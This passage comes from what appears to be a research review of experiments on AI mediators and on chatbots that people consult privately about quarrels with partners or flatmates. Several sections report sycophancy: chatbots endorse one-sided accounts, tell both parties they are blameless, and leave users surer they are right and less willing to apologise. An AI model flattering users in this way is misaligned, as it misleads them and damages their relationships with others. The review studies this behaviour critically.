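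With the AI mediator, average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18. It didn't change significantly with a human mediator or with none. The result without a mediator makes it less likely that the sellers were just cooling down by themselves. The change differed significantly across the three groups (p = .01), but Hale and Gratch don't report separate tests comparing the AI group with each of the other two. The human mediators chose when to intervene, so they may have faced angrier or calmer sellers than the AI did.

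The measure has problems. Hale and Gratch checked the model's scores against human ratings of 50 messages. The scores correlated moderately with the ratings for anger (.58) but hardly at all for sadness (.10) or fear (.03). For anger alone, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .07). The scores also cover only the seller's next message. Mayer observed that people tone themselves down around a mediator, so a seller may have answered the AI politely and then gone back to fighting with the buyer.

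Compassion and joy rose after the AI's messages too, from 0.09 to 0.14, but here the difference between the three groups wasn't significant (p = .11).

### Finding a better trade

Hale and Gratch also measured how good the deals were for both sides together. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered. A side's score for a deal was:

score = sum over the issues of (points on the issue × how far that side got its way, from 0 to 1)

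The buyer always had 57 points on getting a refund, 16 on having the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 on an apology. Sellers put an average of about 39 points on refusing the refund, 30 on having the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping their own review up and 15 on an apology.

If the buyer and seller agree to leave everything as it is, the buyer gets 14 points and the average seller 55, for a joint score of 69. If the seller gives half the money back and the buyer removes the bad review, the buyer gets 28.5 points and the seller 65.5, for a joint score of 94. If they walk away without a deal, both get zero.

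Such trades are easier to find when the two sides care about different things. Hale and Gratch measured this difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points, which is 0 when the lists have the same proportions and 1 when they don't overlap. A seller with the average priorities would score below 0.1 with this buyer, and one who cared only about the buyer's review would score above 0.7.

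The more room there was for trades, the better the AI seemed to do compared with human mediators. This pattern was significant for the seller's score (p = .04), only marginally significant for the joint score (p = .056), and not significant for the buyer's score (p = .16). Hale and Gratch didn't compare joint scores with those of people who had no mediator, so it's unclear whether the AI helped people find better deals than they would have found by themselves.

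One likely reason for the AI's advantage is that it proposed trades more often, at 38% of its opportunities compared with 7% for human mediators. For example, it asked whether the two sides would accept either a full refund, with the buyer returning the jersey and paying for shipping, or a partial refund, with the buyer keeping it. In contrast, a human mediator told the two sides that they would "have to make some compromises".

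Proposing trades could help with the current dispute but do harm in the next one. The Maryland small-claims results suggest the same about human mediators who offered solutions. Hale and Gratch's experiment ended after one dispute, so it can't show whether the sellers learned anything.

A reasonable trade doesn't always end an argument about blame. In one dispute over a jersey, a human mediator suggested that the buyer return it for a refund, and both sides were willing. Then they argued about who should apologise. The seller got angry again, said "I don't negotiate with customers like this", and the talks failed.

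The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about escalation is that the buyer was a machine. Quarrels often escalate because each person's anger feeds the other's, and here only one side was a person. The experiment suggests that an AI mediator can briefly calm someone who is arguing with an angry chatbot. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a mediator can calm two people arguing with each other, like Dana and Joe.

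### What observers like in a mediator

Two earlier studies used the same dispute with humans on both sides. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues first had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished arguments exchange by exchange and rate the need to intervene from one to ten. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in arguments that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those that ended with one, and they were higher when the disputants had reported more frustration. An AI can apparently detect, at least roughly, when an argument is going badly.

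The researchers then showed 106 people an argument with two possible interventions, one by the AI and one by a novice human, without revealing which was which. The AI's intervention was preferred by 71 people and the human's by 35. These people were onlookers, though, and someone in the middle of an argument may respond less favorably to a well-written message.

The second study involved 98 disputes, each with two disputants and a novice mediator. The disputants settled 81% of the time when the mediator stepped in and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators considered themselves more helpful than the disputants considered them.

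Hale and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the same disputes, with the mediator's messages removed, and mark where it would have stepped in. Disputants felt better about the outcome, the process and their relationship when the human mediator's timing was closer to the model's. In the half of disputes where the timing was most alike, 11% ended without a deal, compared with 29% in the other half. The link between timing and ending without a deal wasn't quite significant in a test across all the disputes (p = .08).

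Hale and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could mediate well, but a simpler explanation is that some disputes are calmer than others. In a calm dispute, neither the human nor the model has much reason to step in, so their timing matches automatically, while a long and angry one gives them many chances to differ. Calm disputes are also easier to settle, so similar timing could go with good outcomes even if the model were a poor mediator. The researchers also checked whether the human and the model had the same kind of reason for stepping in, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand. Agreement on reasons is less affected by how calm the dispute is, and it also went with fewer failures (p = .013). But a human who misreads a dispute may do badly for many reasons besides disagreeing with GPT-4o, and no disputant in either study received a message from an AI mediator.

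Hale and colleagues worry that people may over-rely on an AI mediator. They may keep trusting one that did well at first, or defer to it entirely, when a mediator should only guide them. This concern is about reliance during mediation, though it could plausibly lead to longer-term over-reliance.

### A second look at a finished deal

The strongest results for a neutral AI between two people come from a sale in which nobody had a grievance. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) randomly assigned 344 people to two groups and had them negotiate the price of a web domain in pairs. One person played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake and was selling it, and the other played a small business owner who wanted to buy it. In one group, each pair's deal was final. In the other, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed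 a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it.

Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs. People in this group were more satisfied with the final deal than people in the other group (5.64 against 4.90 out of 7) and thought it was fairer (5.55 against 4.84). The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 deals and mostly added details people had forgotten to discuss, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

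Bringing in the AI after the two sides have agreed is clever, because during a negotiation people hide what they want so that the other side can't use it against them. A buyer who needs the domain by Friday, for example, will pay more if the seller finds out. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. Similarly, after Dana and Joe had agreed to clean on alternate weekends, each could privately tell a chatbot what still bothered them. It might find that Joe would happily clean the oven if he could do it at 3 a.m.

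This order also seems better for people's ability to settle disputes, because they have to reach an agreement before the AI improves it. They might become careless if they knew the AI would fix their agreement, but they would still be talking to each other. Private sessions with an AI can instead come before the talks. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes software that prepares people for mediation this way.

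Yang and Nyarko point out that some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention people got in an interview, or from hearing that an offer is good for everyone, because the other group had nothing comparable. They also measured satisfaction immediately, before anyone could have carried out the deal. Nobody in the experiment had called anyone selfish, so there was little hostility for the AI to reduce or increase.

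They also describe older negotiation software that tried to improve finished deals, with less success. In one study, 14 pairs reached this stage with a deal that could have been better for both, and only three improved it. Users had to reopen the negotiation themselves, and they said this brought back the unpleasant parts of bargaining. An AI that passes proposals between the two sides can spare people this, which may well prevent some arguments but also means they don't practise the part of a dispute they most need to practise.

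### Rooting for one's own bot

Instead of one neutral AI, each person could have an AI of their own. Zhang, Hou and Shao compared the two arrangements in a study of couples presented at the CHI conference in 2026. With proxy agents, each partner's AI argued that partner's side of a disagreement. With the mediator, a single neutral AI summarised both sides, and the partners then discussed the problem themselves. OwnYourAI's *Two Bots, One Couple*, a consultancy's summary of the study, gives these average ratings:

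| What participants rated | Proxy agents | Neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in an alliance with the AI | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Fairness | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Feeling left out of the process | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Threat to the boundaries of the relationship | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Motivation to repair things | 4.2 | 5.1 |

The neutral AI did better on every measure. The summary doesn't give the number of couples, but it quotes someone labelled P12, so presumably at least 12 people took part. Its headline figures also don't match its averages. It reports 70% higher motivation to repair with the mediator, but the average of 5.1 is only about 21% higher than 4.2, so the direction of these results is easier to trust than their size.

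One man said, "I was rooting for my bot to win the point", and felt he finally had an ally who understood him. Others also used partisan language. This is the closest direct evidence that an AI can turn a couple's disagreement into a contest. Unlike the evidence from jerseys and web domains, it came from couples discussing their own relationship.

However, the contest was between advocates, without the judge that Chan and colleagues fear. The man was pleased because someone was on his side, as he might have been with a loyal friend. The result therefore fits the theory of rival alliances better than the fear of a judge, and it applies most directly to couples who each consult a private chatbot and then compare answers.

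The neutral AI was closer to a chatbot that Dana and Joe might share, and people took sides less when they used it. That counts slightly against the fear that a shared chatbot makes people competitive, but the neutral AI summarised both positions without saying which was right. The study's summary also doesn't mention any couples who talked without an AI, so people might have taken sides even less in a plain conversation.

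Participants said that watching the argument happen "over there" made it less intense, so rooting for a bot didn't necessarily make them angrier. Some also saw themselves more clearly. One asked, "Do I really sound that rigid?" after reading what the AI had written. Joe might be more willing to believe that he keeps complaining about the rent if he saw a bot do it for the third time than if Dana told him.

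The results for involvement are more worrying. About half the participants thought their proxy had represented them accurately, but even an accurate proxy could leave someone feeling like "a spectator to my own relationship". People who had used proxies were also less motivated to repair things. A couple who regularly let bots argue for them might lose practice at settling disputes and also come to care less about the outcome. Participants seem to have seen this risk, since they thought proxies were acceptable only for minor practical matters, and only if both partners agreed.

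*Scaffolded Vulnerability*, the study of couples who used a shared chatbot to open up to each other, suggests two ways to reduce these problems. A chatbot could talk about what "we" might do, so that neither partner sees it as belonging to the other. It could also stop helping once the couple have adopted its supportive habits as their own. Most chatbots cannot detect when that has happened, and their makers have little commercial reason to find out.

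### Older machines in the middle

Software mediated between people before modern chatbots existed. Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, paired 48 Hebrew-speaking and 48 Arabic-speaking students at the University of Haifa. The two students in each pair sat in separate rooms and made a comic strip together about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They chose the text from 157 ready-made phrases, which the software showed each student in their own language. Experts had marked every phrase as likely to escalate the conflict, calm it or do neither.

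The automated mediator used these marks to estimate how heated the story was, giving less weight to older frames. It then sent questions that human specialists had written in advance. Unusually, it was supposed to escalate the conflict first. If the students kept the story too polite, it asked them to choose phrases that showed their own views. It asked for ideas about a solution only after that. The researchers reasoned that people need to bring a disagreement into the open before they can settle it, so a rise in hostility may sometimes help them reach an agreement.

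Average anger towards the other group fell from 3.38 to 2.40 with the automated mediator, and from 3.04 to 2.18 with trained human mediators. Willingness to compromise didn't change significantly. The students trusted the automated mediator less than the human ones (4.44 against 5.15 out of 6), although 36 of the 48 who used it thought it was a person. People might respond differently to a mediator they know is a chatbot.

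Zancanaro and colleagues gave every pair a mediator, because in early trials pairs without one couldn't keep the activity going and ended up with no story. The students' anger may therefore have fallen because they made a story together, and any mediator who kept them working on it might have been as effective.

*Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (2018) had a better comparison. In this study, 32 pairs of children aged three to six played for 50 minutes while a robot called Keepon told them when to change activities. In one of the two conditions, it also pointed out when the children had started fighting over a toy and suggested constructive ways to resolve the conflict. Children in that condition were more likely to resolve their conflicts constructively. The robot was present in both conditions, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

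The robot helped most by pointing out conflicts as they started. Adults may need this too, because they are often well into an argument before they realise it. But Dana would usually tell a phone chatbot about an argument only afterwards.

*What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of three mediators for a meeting about splitting up a company: a human, a screen and a robot that a person controlled remotely. The robot had a good effect on the number and type of agreements and left people more satisfied with the outcome. Because a person operated the robot, the result is better evidence of how people react to a robot's presence than of whether a machine can mediate.

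With large language models, ready-made phrases were no longer necessary. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a prototype for minor legal disputes, such as one about a broken camera. GPT-4 could suggest a milder version of an angry message, draft a message for a human mediator, or step into the conversation itself. The team found the results promising on examples but didn't test the prototype on people with a dispute. They thought considerable study was needed before letting the model step in on its own.

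### The missing verdict

No published experiment seems to have had an AI tell both sides of a dispute who is right and then measured how hostile they became. That is the test most needed to assess the fear that AI referees make disputes worse. The AI mediators in these experiments can't stand in for it, because their designers mostly told them not to judge. Hale and Gratch told GPT-5 to be neutral and to guide people towards a voluntary agreement, and Westermann and colleagues told GPT-4 not to take anyone's side. The good results come from AIs with instructions like these, but a person who asks ChatGPT "who's right?" is asking it to judge.

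One robot experiment comes fairly close to putting an AI between two sides. Weisswange and colleagues describe a study in which a team member working for the researchers insulted the others or criticised their work during a task, and a robot then stepped in to repair the damage. The robot's intervention made people more aware that someone had broken a social norm. That could help if the offender apologises, but when both people in a quarrel feel insulted, pointing out one person's offence might give the other a new reason to be angry. The attack in the study was staged, so the offender had no real pride to defend.

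*From Moderation to Mediation*, which studies hostile Reddit threads, has models judge how fair each person's arguments are. However, the users who responded to the mediation were also simulated by language models. Their language became less toxic after a mediator's message, but they remained almost as argumentative as before. These reactions are weak evidence of how people would respond, because a simulated user has no friends to impress and won't keep worrying about being called unfair.

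The jersey dispute would suit the missing test well. Researchers could use two human disputants, keep the neutral-AI and no-mediator groups, and add a group in which the AI reads both accounts and announces who is in the right. They would need to keep recording after the announcement, since the person who lost is the most likely to respond to it.

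## Experiments in which one side consults a chatbot alone

Several teams have tested an AI that talks to only one side of a quarrel. These experiments are easier to run because the other person doesn't have to take part.

### How a neutral party becomes an ally

A one-sided account and sycophancy both push a chatbot towards siding with the user, even though it has no stake in who is right and could in principle be neutral.

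The effects of a one-sided account and a sycophantic chatbot can add up. Suppose a mutual friend who knew everything would put 50% of the blame on Dana. Dana doesn't mention the rent or the night shifts to her chatbot, so a fair reader of her account would put only 35% on her. A sycophantic chatbot takes off another 15 points and tells her 20%. If the same happens with Joe, each of them thinks the other deserves 80% of the blame. Removing the sycophancy would only bring that down to 65%.

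Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured how often a chatbot tells both people in a quarrel that they were not at fault. They used 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the person who posted not at fault, and each quarrel had a second version told from the other person's side. The chatbots judged each version separately and could answer only that the narrator was "at fault" or "not at fault". The table shows how often they answered "not at fault" for both versions.

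| Chatbot | On its consumer website | Through the interface for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

If Dana and Joe's quarrel were like these, three of the four websites would each have had roughly a two-in-five chance of telling both of them that they had done nothing wrong. Sometimes that answer may be fair, since in some quarrels neither person is at fault. But in a real quarrel the two people would also leave out different facts, which could make a chatbot even more likely to clear both.

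Researchers mostly test chatbots through the developer interface (API), so they may have underestimated how sycophantic chatbots are on their ordinary websites. DeepSeek, however, is less sycophantic on its website than through its API. These results are from spring 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

A chatbot can also take sides without saying who is right. If Dana asks how to deal with her selfish flatmate, Joe, and gets five sensible tips, the chatbot has accepted her view that he is selfish. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that older models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies to requests for advice, compared with 60% for human advisers. It also found that the human preference data developers use to train models tends to reward sycophantic replies.

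Telling the story in the third person may help a little. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) reports that models sided with the teller more often when the account was in the first person, and gave more detached readings when it was in the third. Either way, they rarely left an ambiguous situation open. Only 9 of 72 replies did so, and the rest settled on what had happened, what the other person meant or what to do next. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that verdicts changed with the narrator's viewpoint even when the conflict stayed the same. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed most often. Those that blamed the other person changed only about 9% of the time, so rewording the question may not help that person much once a chatbot has blamed them.

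### What people do with a favourable verdict

In Bolton and Katok's bargaining experiment, students with the fairer proposal were more stubborn, although nobody had told them they were being reasonable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) came close to testing what happens when people are told they are.

The researchers first compared how often humans and 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

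The Reddit readers had also heard only one side, so a one-sided account doesn't always lead to a favourable verdict. But because the researchers picked posts that readers had judged harshly, the comparison can't show how often people who read one-sided accounts judge the poster unfavourably.

The figures for general advice leave out replies that took no clear position on the user's behaviour. The typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 replies. Someone who asks for advice but not a verdict may therefore get no explicit approval, although they could still read approval into the answer.

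The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas, including one about living arrangements and household responsibilities. Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted each dilemma, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had supposedly done. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI for eight rounds.

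All participants then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows how the average ratings of people who got the endorsing AI differed from those of people who got the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|
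| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened. Still, a single conversation made a difference of about 10% in willingness to repair a real relationship. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants whom the chatbot had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had approved of.

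A warm tone didn't change the effect of the endorsing replies on people's judgments, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. A warning label is therefore unlikely to help much. The endorsing replies had more influence on participants who considered their source objective. This could make a chatbot riskier than a loyal friend, because people know that the friend is biased but may think the chatbot is neutral.

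The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. That could explain why they made people less willing to repair things, but the team did not plan this analysis in advance or test the explanation directly.

### Approval compared with what?

The earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for the AIs in the two live chats. The researchers told one AI to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

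The experiments had no neutral AI and no group without an AI, so the half-point difference in willingness to repair could mean that approval made people less willing, that condemnation made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval.

It also isn't obvious that people in the live chat should have been more willing to apologise. Nobody else had judged their conflicts, and some of them were presumably in the right. Someone who always gives in to a partner might benefit from hearing that they have a point. The experiment didn't measure escalation either, since the other person never received a message, but it does suggest how escalation could happen. If Dana is surer that she is right and less inclined to apologise, Joe has less reason to back down, and the quarrel may last longer.

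Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. A second step removed any leftover flattery from the neutral AI's responses. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did.

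These outcomes differ from feeling right or wanting to apologise, but they are similar enough that the critical AI may have produced much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. People may instead have taken the neutral AI's replies as approval, in which case both AIs hardened people's positions. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group that used no AI.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 1,500 people on economic decisions rather than quarrels, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI before deciding, while a comparison group decided without one. The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer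 together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version brought them together less, but didn't leave them further apart than people with no AI.

This surprised experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the AI's arguments and took its flattery into account. People who used AI at least weekly moved towards the middle more than others did, which fits that explanation.

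In these tasks, sycophancy on its own didn't push people apart, which is encouraging. But the AI didn't have to rely on a participant's version of events, because the researchers had written the descriptions of the decisions. In a quarrel, the facts that might change Dana's mind are mostly facts about Joe, and the chatbot has only the ones she chose to include. She also has more at stake emotionally than someone dividing up an imaginary portfolio.

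### Wanting to come back

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the AI more. They were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, both in the live chat and in the imagined conflicts where the researchers varied the tone.

The paper describes this as promoting dependence, but intending to return doesn't show that someone has lost a skill. Participants answered a question about future use after reading a reply or having one conversation, and nobody observed how they handled their next conflict. The alternative in the comparison was an AI that had criticised their behaviour, which people would probably not be keen to use again.

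Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing dependence in a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had up to 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving a questionable decision such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to an AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others. These results compare only the two chatbots, because the measures were weekly and the group with no AI answered surveys only at the start and end.

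In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues looked at what people expected after a single conversation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI thought it would take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them, and felt less need to talk about the problem further. The effects were small, and smaller still when they had a romantic partner in mind.

This is some evidence for the fear of over-reliance, since Dana may never raise the cleaning with Joe if she feels she has already talked it through. However, the participants were thinking of talking to someone they would go to for advice, usually not the person they had fallen out with. Skipping a call to a sister after venting to a chatbot is a smaller loss than skipping the talk with Joe.

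People may choose the sycophantic version even after trying the alternatives. When 500 people briefly used all three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that, in real conversations, chatbots are most often sycophantic when giving relationship advice.

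### Preparing one flatmate for a talk

Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus studied a dispute much like Dana and Joe's in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (June 2026). Each participant played one of three flatmates who had to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. Before negotiating, participants had a private conversation of 8 to 10 minutes with either an AI or a professional human mediator. The AI had no information about what the other two flatmates wanted.

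The AI consisted of several modules built on GPT-4o. One estimated what the participant cared about, another wrote the messages, and a third could reject a message before the participant saw it. The AI was instructed to ask questions and not to suggest solutions.

In the first study, 20 students talked to the AI and 18 to a human. Afterwards, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that everyone could do well out of the negotiation. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other flatmates.

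The AI validated participants in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. GPT-4o flagged the validating messages, and a person then removed the false positives. Participants often remarked that the AI was "too positive".

Participants also rated how important each of the three issues was to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 points after talking to the AI and fell by 0.36 points after talking to a human. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign that people were becoming entrenched and the fall as a sign that they were becoming more flexible.

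The human mediators also heard only one side, as they do in a caucus, but they still made people more flexible. The AI estimated participants' preferences more accurately than the humans did, so its failure wasn't due to misunderstanding them.

But affirmation may not have caused the difference. Following its script, the AI first asked participants what they wanted, how much it mattered and where their limits were, and only later asked about the other flatmates. In a ten-minute conversation, that could make people more attached to their wishes even without flattery. The rise of 0.20 is also small, and with 20 people, a few unusual participants could easily have produced it.

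In the second study, Bergen and Kraus instructed the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers, and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" It also had to ask how likely a plan was to work and whether the participant had a backup. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the share for human mediators. The checking module rejected 22.2% of draft messages, up from 2.6%.

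Twenty-two students used this version. Their confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41 out of 5. Trust in the mediator rose from 3.00 to 3.41, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose from 3.68 to 4.09, but neither change was statistically significant. A sample this small could miss a real improvement, so these results don't show that people trust a less flattering AI less.

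The second study shows that developers can reduce flattery by changing the instructions. It doesn't show that the change made anyone more flexible, because Bergen and Kraus report the ratings of importance only for the first study. They also didn't randomly assign people to the old and new versions. Participants didn't go on to negotiate in either study, and someone who feels confident and attached to their position might do well in a negotiation or might be hard to live with.

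### A chatbot compared with a writing exercise

A larger trial had more favourable results for private use. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports on 258 people who had a specific problem in a romantic relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 130 of them to one conversation with Amanda, a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist, and 128 to a writing exercise of similar length.

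People in the writing group imagined a third party instead of talking to one like the other group. They described a recent disagreement with their partner, then wrote about how it would look to a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone, what made that view hard to adopt, and how they could adopt it over the next two weeks.

The researchers measured 14 outcomes before the session, straight after it and two weeks later. In the two groups taken together, every outcome improved except confidence in the relationship. The table gives the average scores for four of the outcomes at each point.

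| Outcome | Amanda | Writing exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about the problem | 3.92, 3.57, 3.20 | 3.50, 3.37, 2.82 |
| Communication about the problem | 4.63, 5.09, 5.30 | 4.62, 5.09, 5.33 |
| Constructive communication in conflicts | 6.25, 6.54, 6.66 | 6.48, 6.50, 6.69 |
| Satisfaction with the relationship | 15.89, 16.30, 16.46 | 16.58, 16.75, 16.95 |

The two groups improved by similar amounts. Their changes differed significantly on only one measure, a pattern in which the partner presses for a discussion and the participant withdraws. People who had talked to Amanda reported less of this straight afterwards, but the difference was no longer significant two weeks later. The writing group was less distressed overall, but it had been so before the trial began.

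These results count against the idea that consulting a chatbot privately usually makes relationships worse. On average, communication seemed to improve over the next two weeks, when it probably would have suffered if Amanda had hardened people against their partners.

The trial had no untreated group, however, so some of the problems may have eased on their own. The improvements were also mostly small, and the researchers left out people who didn't finish the session. The participants' partners never gave their own view, so an improvement in "communication" means that the participant thought it had improved.

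The participants were also easier to help than many real users. The researchers excluded people who reported violence, frequent emotional abuse or recent suicidal thoughts, and those who remained were mostly happy with their relationships. Even so, three conversations contained a possible sign that the person was at risk, and Amanda followed up on only one.

People who did the writing exercise, in which they took the neutral view themselves, did about as well as those who used Amanda. That may be the more interesting result for concerns about over-reliance, because taking a neutral view is a skill people could use in their next argument without a chatbot. The trial didn't test whether Amanda's users learned anything similar. They rated Amanda's support and empathy highly but gave it a middling 3.64 out of 5 for offering new insights or perspectives.

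### The same model with different instructions

The mediator in Amanda, Bergen and Kraus's study and the AIs in Cheng and colleagues' live chat all ran on GPT-4o. The different results must therefore come mostly from the instructions the researchers gave the model, the comparison groups they used, and what they measured.

A therapist can validate a feeling without endorsing what someone did about it, so Amanda's instructions to offer validation and empathy did not necessarily call for sycophancy. "It makes sense that you're exhausted" leaves open whether Dana should have sent Joe a photo of the sink at work. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic AI, by contrast, had to treat the user's actions as justified.

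Amanda also had to ask one question at a time and wait at least ten exchanges before giving advice. The live chats in Cheng and colleagues' experiment ended after eight exchanges. More questions give users more chances to mention the rent, although they can still choose to leave it out. Bergen and Kraus's mediator also asked questions, and people still became more attached to their positions, so questions may need to cover the other person's side early on.

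The conversations also had different purposes. Amanda's users had a current problem with someone they would see that evening or soon after, and the chatbot was meant to help them improve the situation. Cheng and colleagues asked people to recall a past conflict and told them they could ask the AI to judge it. Some of those conflicts may have been long over, with little left to repair.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Vowels and colleagues didn't ask people whether they felt more in the right or more willing to apologise, so Amanda's users could have become surer of themselves and still talked to their partners more constructively. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow anyone for two weeks, so the effects they found may have faded once people spoke to the other person.

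An ordinary chatbot doesn't have Amanda's instructions. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time, so someone who just asked a chatbot "was I wrong?" was probably getting something closer to that AI than to Amanda. Dana could ask her chatbot to question her about Joe's side before giving an opinion, but she would have to think of that while still annoyed about the oven.

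## Trials of tools that coach people through conflict

Some researchers have built AI coaches that prompt people to consider the other side, even when the user hasn't asked for this. If AI can strengthen people's ability to settle disputes, which critics fear it weakens, the effect is most likely to appear with these tools.

A tool that helps people while they use it may not improve their skill afterwards. Suppose Dana sends Joe six hostile messages in a typical argument, but only two when an app checks her messages first. If she deletes the app and then sends three, she has learned something. If she goes back to six, she has gained no lasting skill. If she sends eight, the fear of over-reliance looks justified. These three outcomes can't be told apart while she is still using the app.

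### Practising on a simulated opponent

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) tested people without the tool they had trained with. The tool, also called Rehearsal, lets users practise a quarrel with a character played by GPT-4. It draws on a theory that sorts what people say in a dispute by whether it appeals to rights (rules and standards of fairness), power or interests (what each person wants or needs). "We agreed it was your turn to clean the kitchen" appeals to rights. "Clean it or I'm moving out" appeals to power. "I can't relax in a dirty kitchen, so what would make this easier for you?" appeals to interests. Threats tend to provoke more threats, so the training encourages people to discuss interests and propose solutions.

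The character starts out dissatisfied. For each message the user writes, the tool labels the type of appeal, offers alternatives and rates how likely each one is to make things worse. A fast-forward button shows how the character might reply. Dana could therefore see how the character might respond to a threat to move out before she made that threat to Joe.

Overly agreeable models are a problem in practice tools too. When the researchers simply told GPT-4 to play the angry character, it gave in too quickly, even if the user had offered nothing. Practising against such an opponent could teach people that any approach works. The researchers got more realistic quarrels by making GPT-4 choose a type of appeal before writing each message, and by keeping a running score of how close the quarrel was to resolution.

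In the trial, 40 people got a four-minute video on the theory and a list of strategies, and half of them also practised with Rehearsal. Everyone had up to 25 minutes to prepare, then argued without the tool, by text, with a researcher about a situation they hadn't seen before. The researcher, who didn't know who had practised, started out hostile, retaliated if the participant was hostile too, and softened if the participant kept cooperating. The table shows how often, on average, participants made each type of move in their ten turns.

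| Move | Practised with Rehearsal | Video and list only |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposing a solution | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Using threats or coercion (power) | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Appealing to rules or norms (rights) | About 0 | 0.5 |

The increase in cooperative moves is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001 for discussing interests). The fall in threats is less certain (p = .028), because it was one of eight comparisons and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for that number. Still, the trial tested people's skill without the tool, and those who had practised with AI did better.

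The comparison group hadn't practised with anyone, so role-play with a patient friend might have worked as well. The test also favoured what the tool taught, because the researcher softened when people cooperated, and Joe might not respond that way. The table only counts moves, so it doesn't show whether people reached a better settlement.

The two groups didn't differ significantly on a quiz about the strategies. Practice mainly helped people use the strategies, which one person in the comparison group found "a lot harder to implement and stick to" than to read about. This fits the idea that people learn from a third party by doing some of the work themselves.

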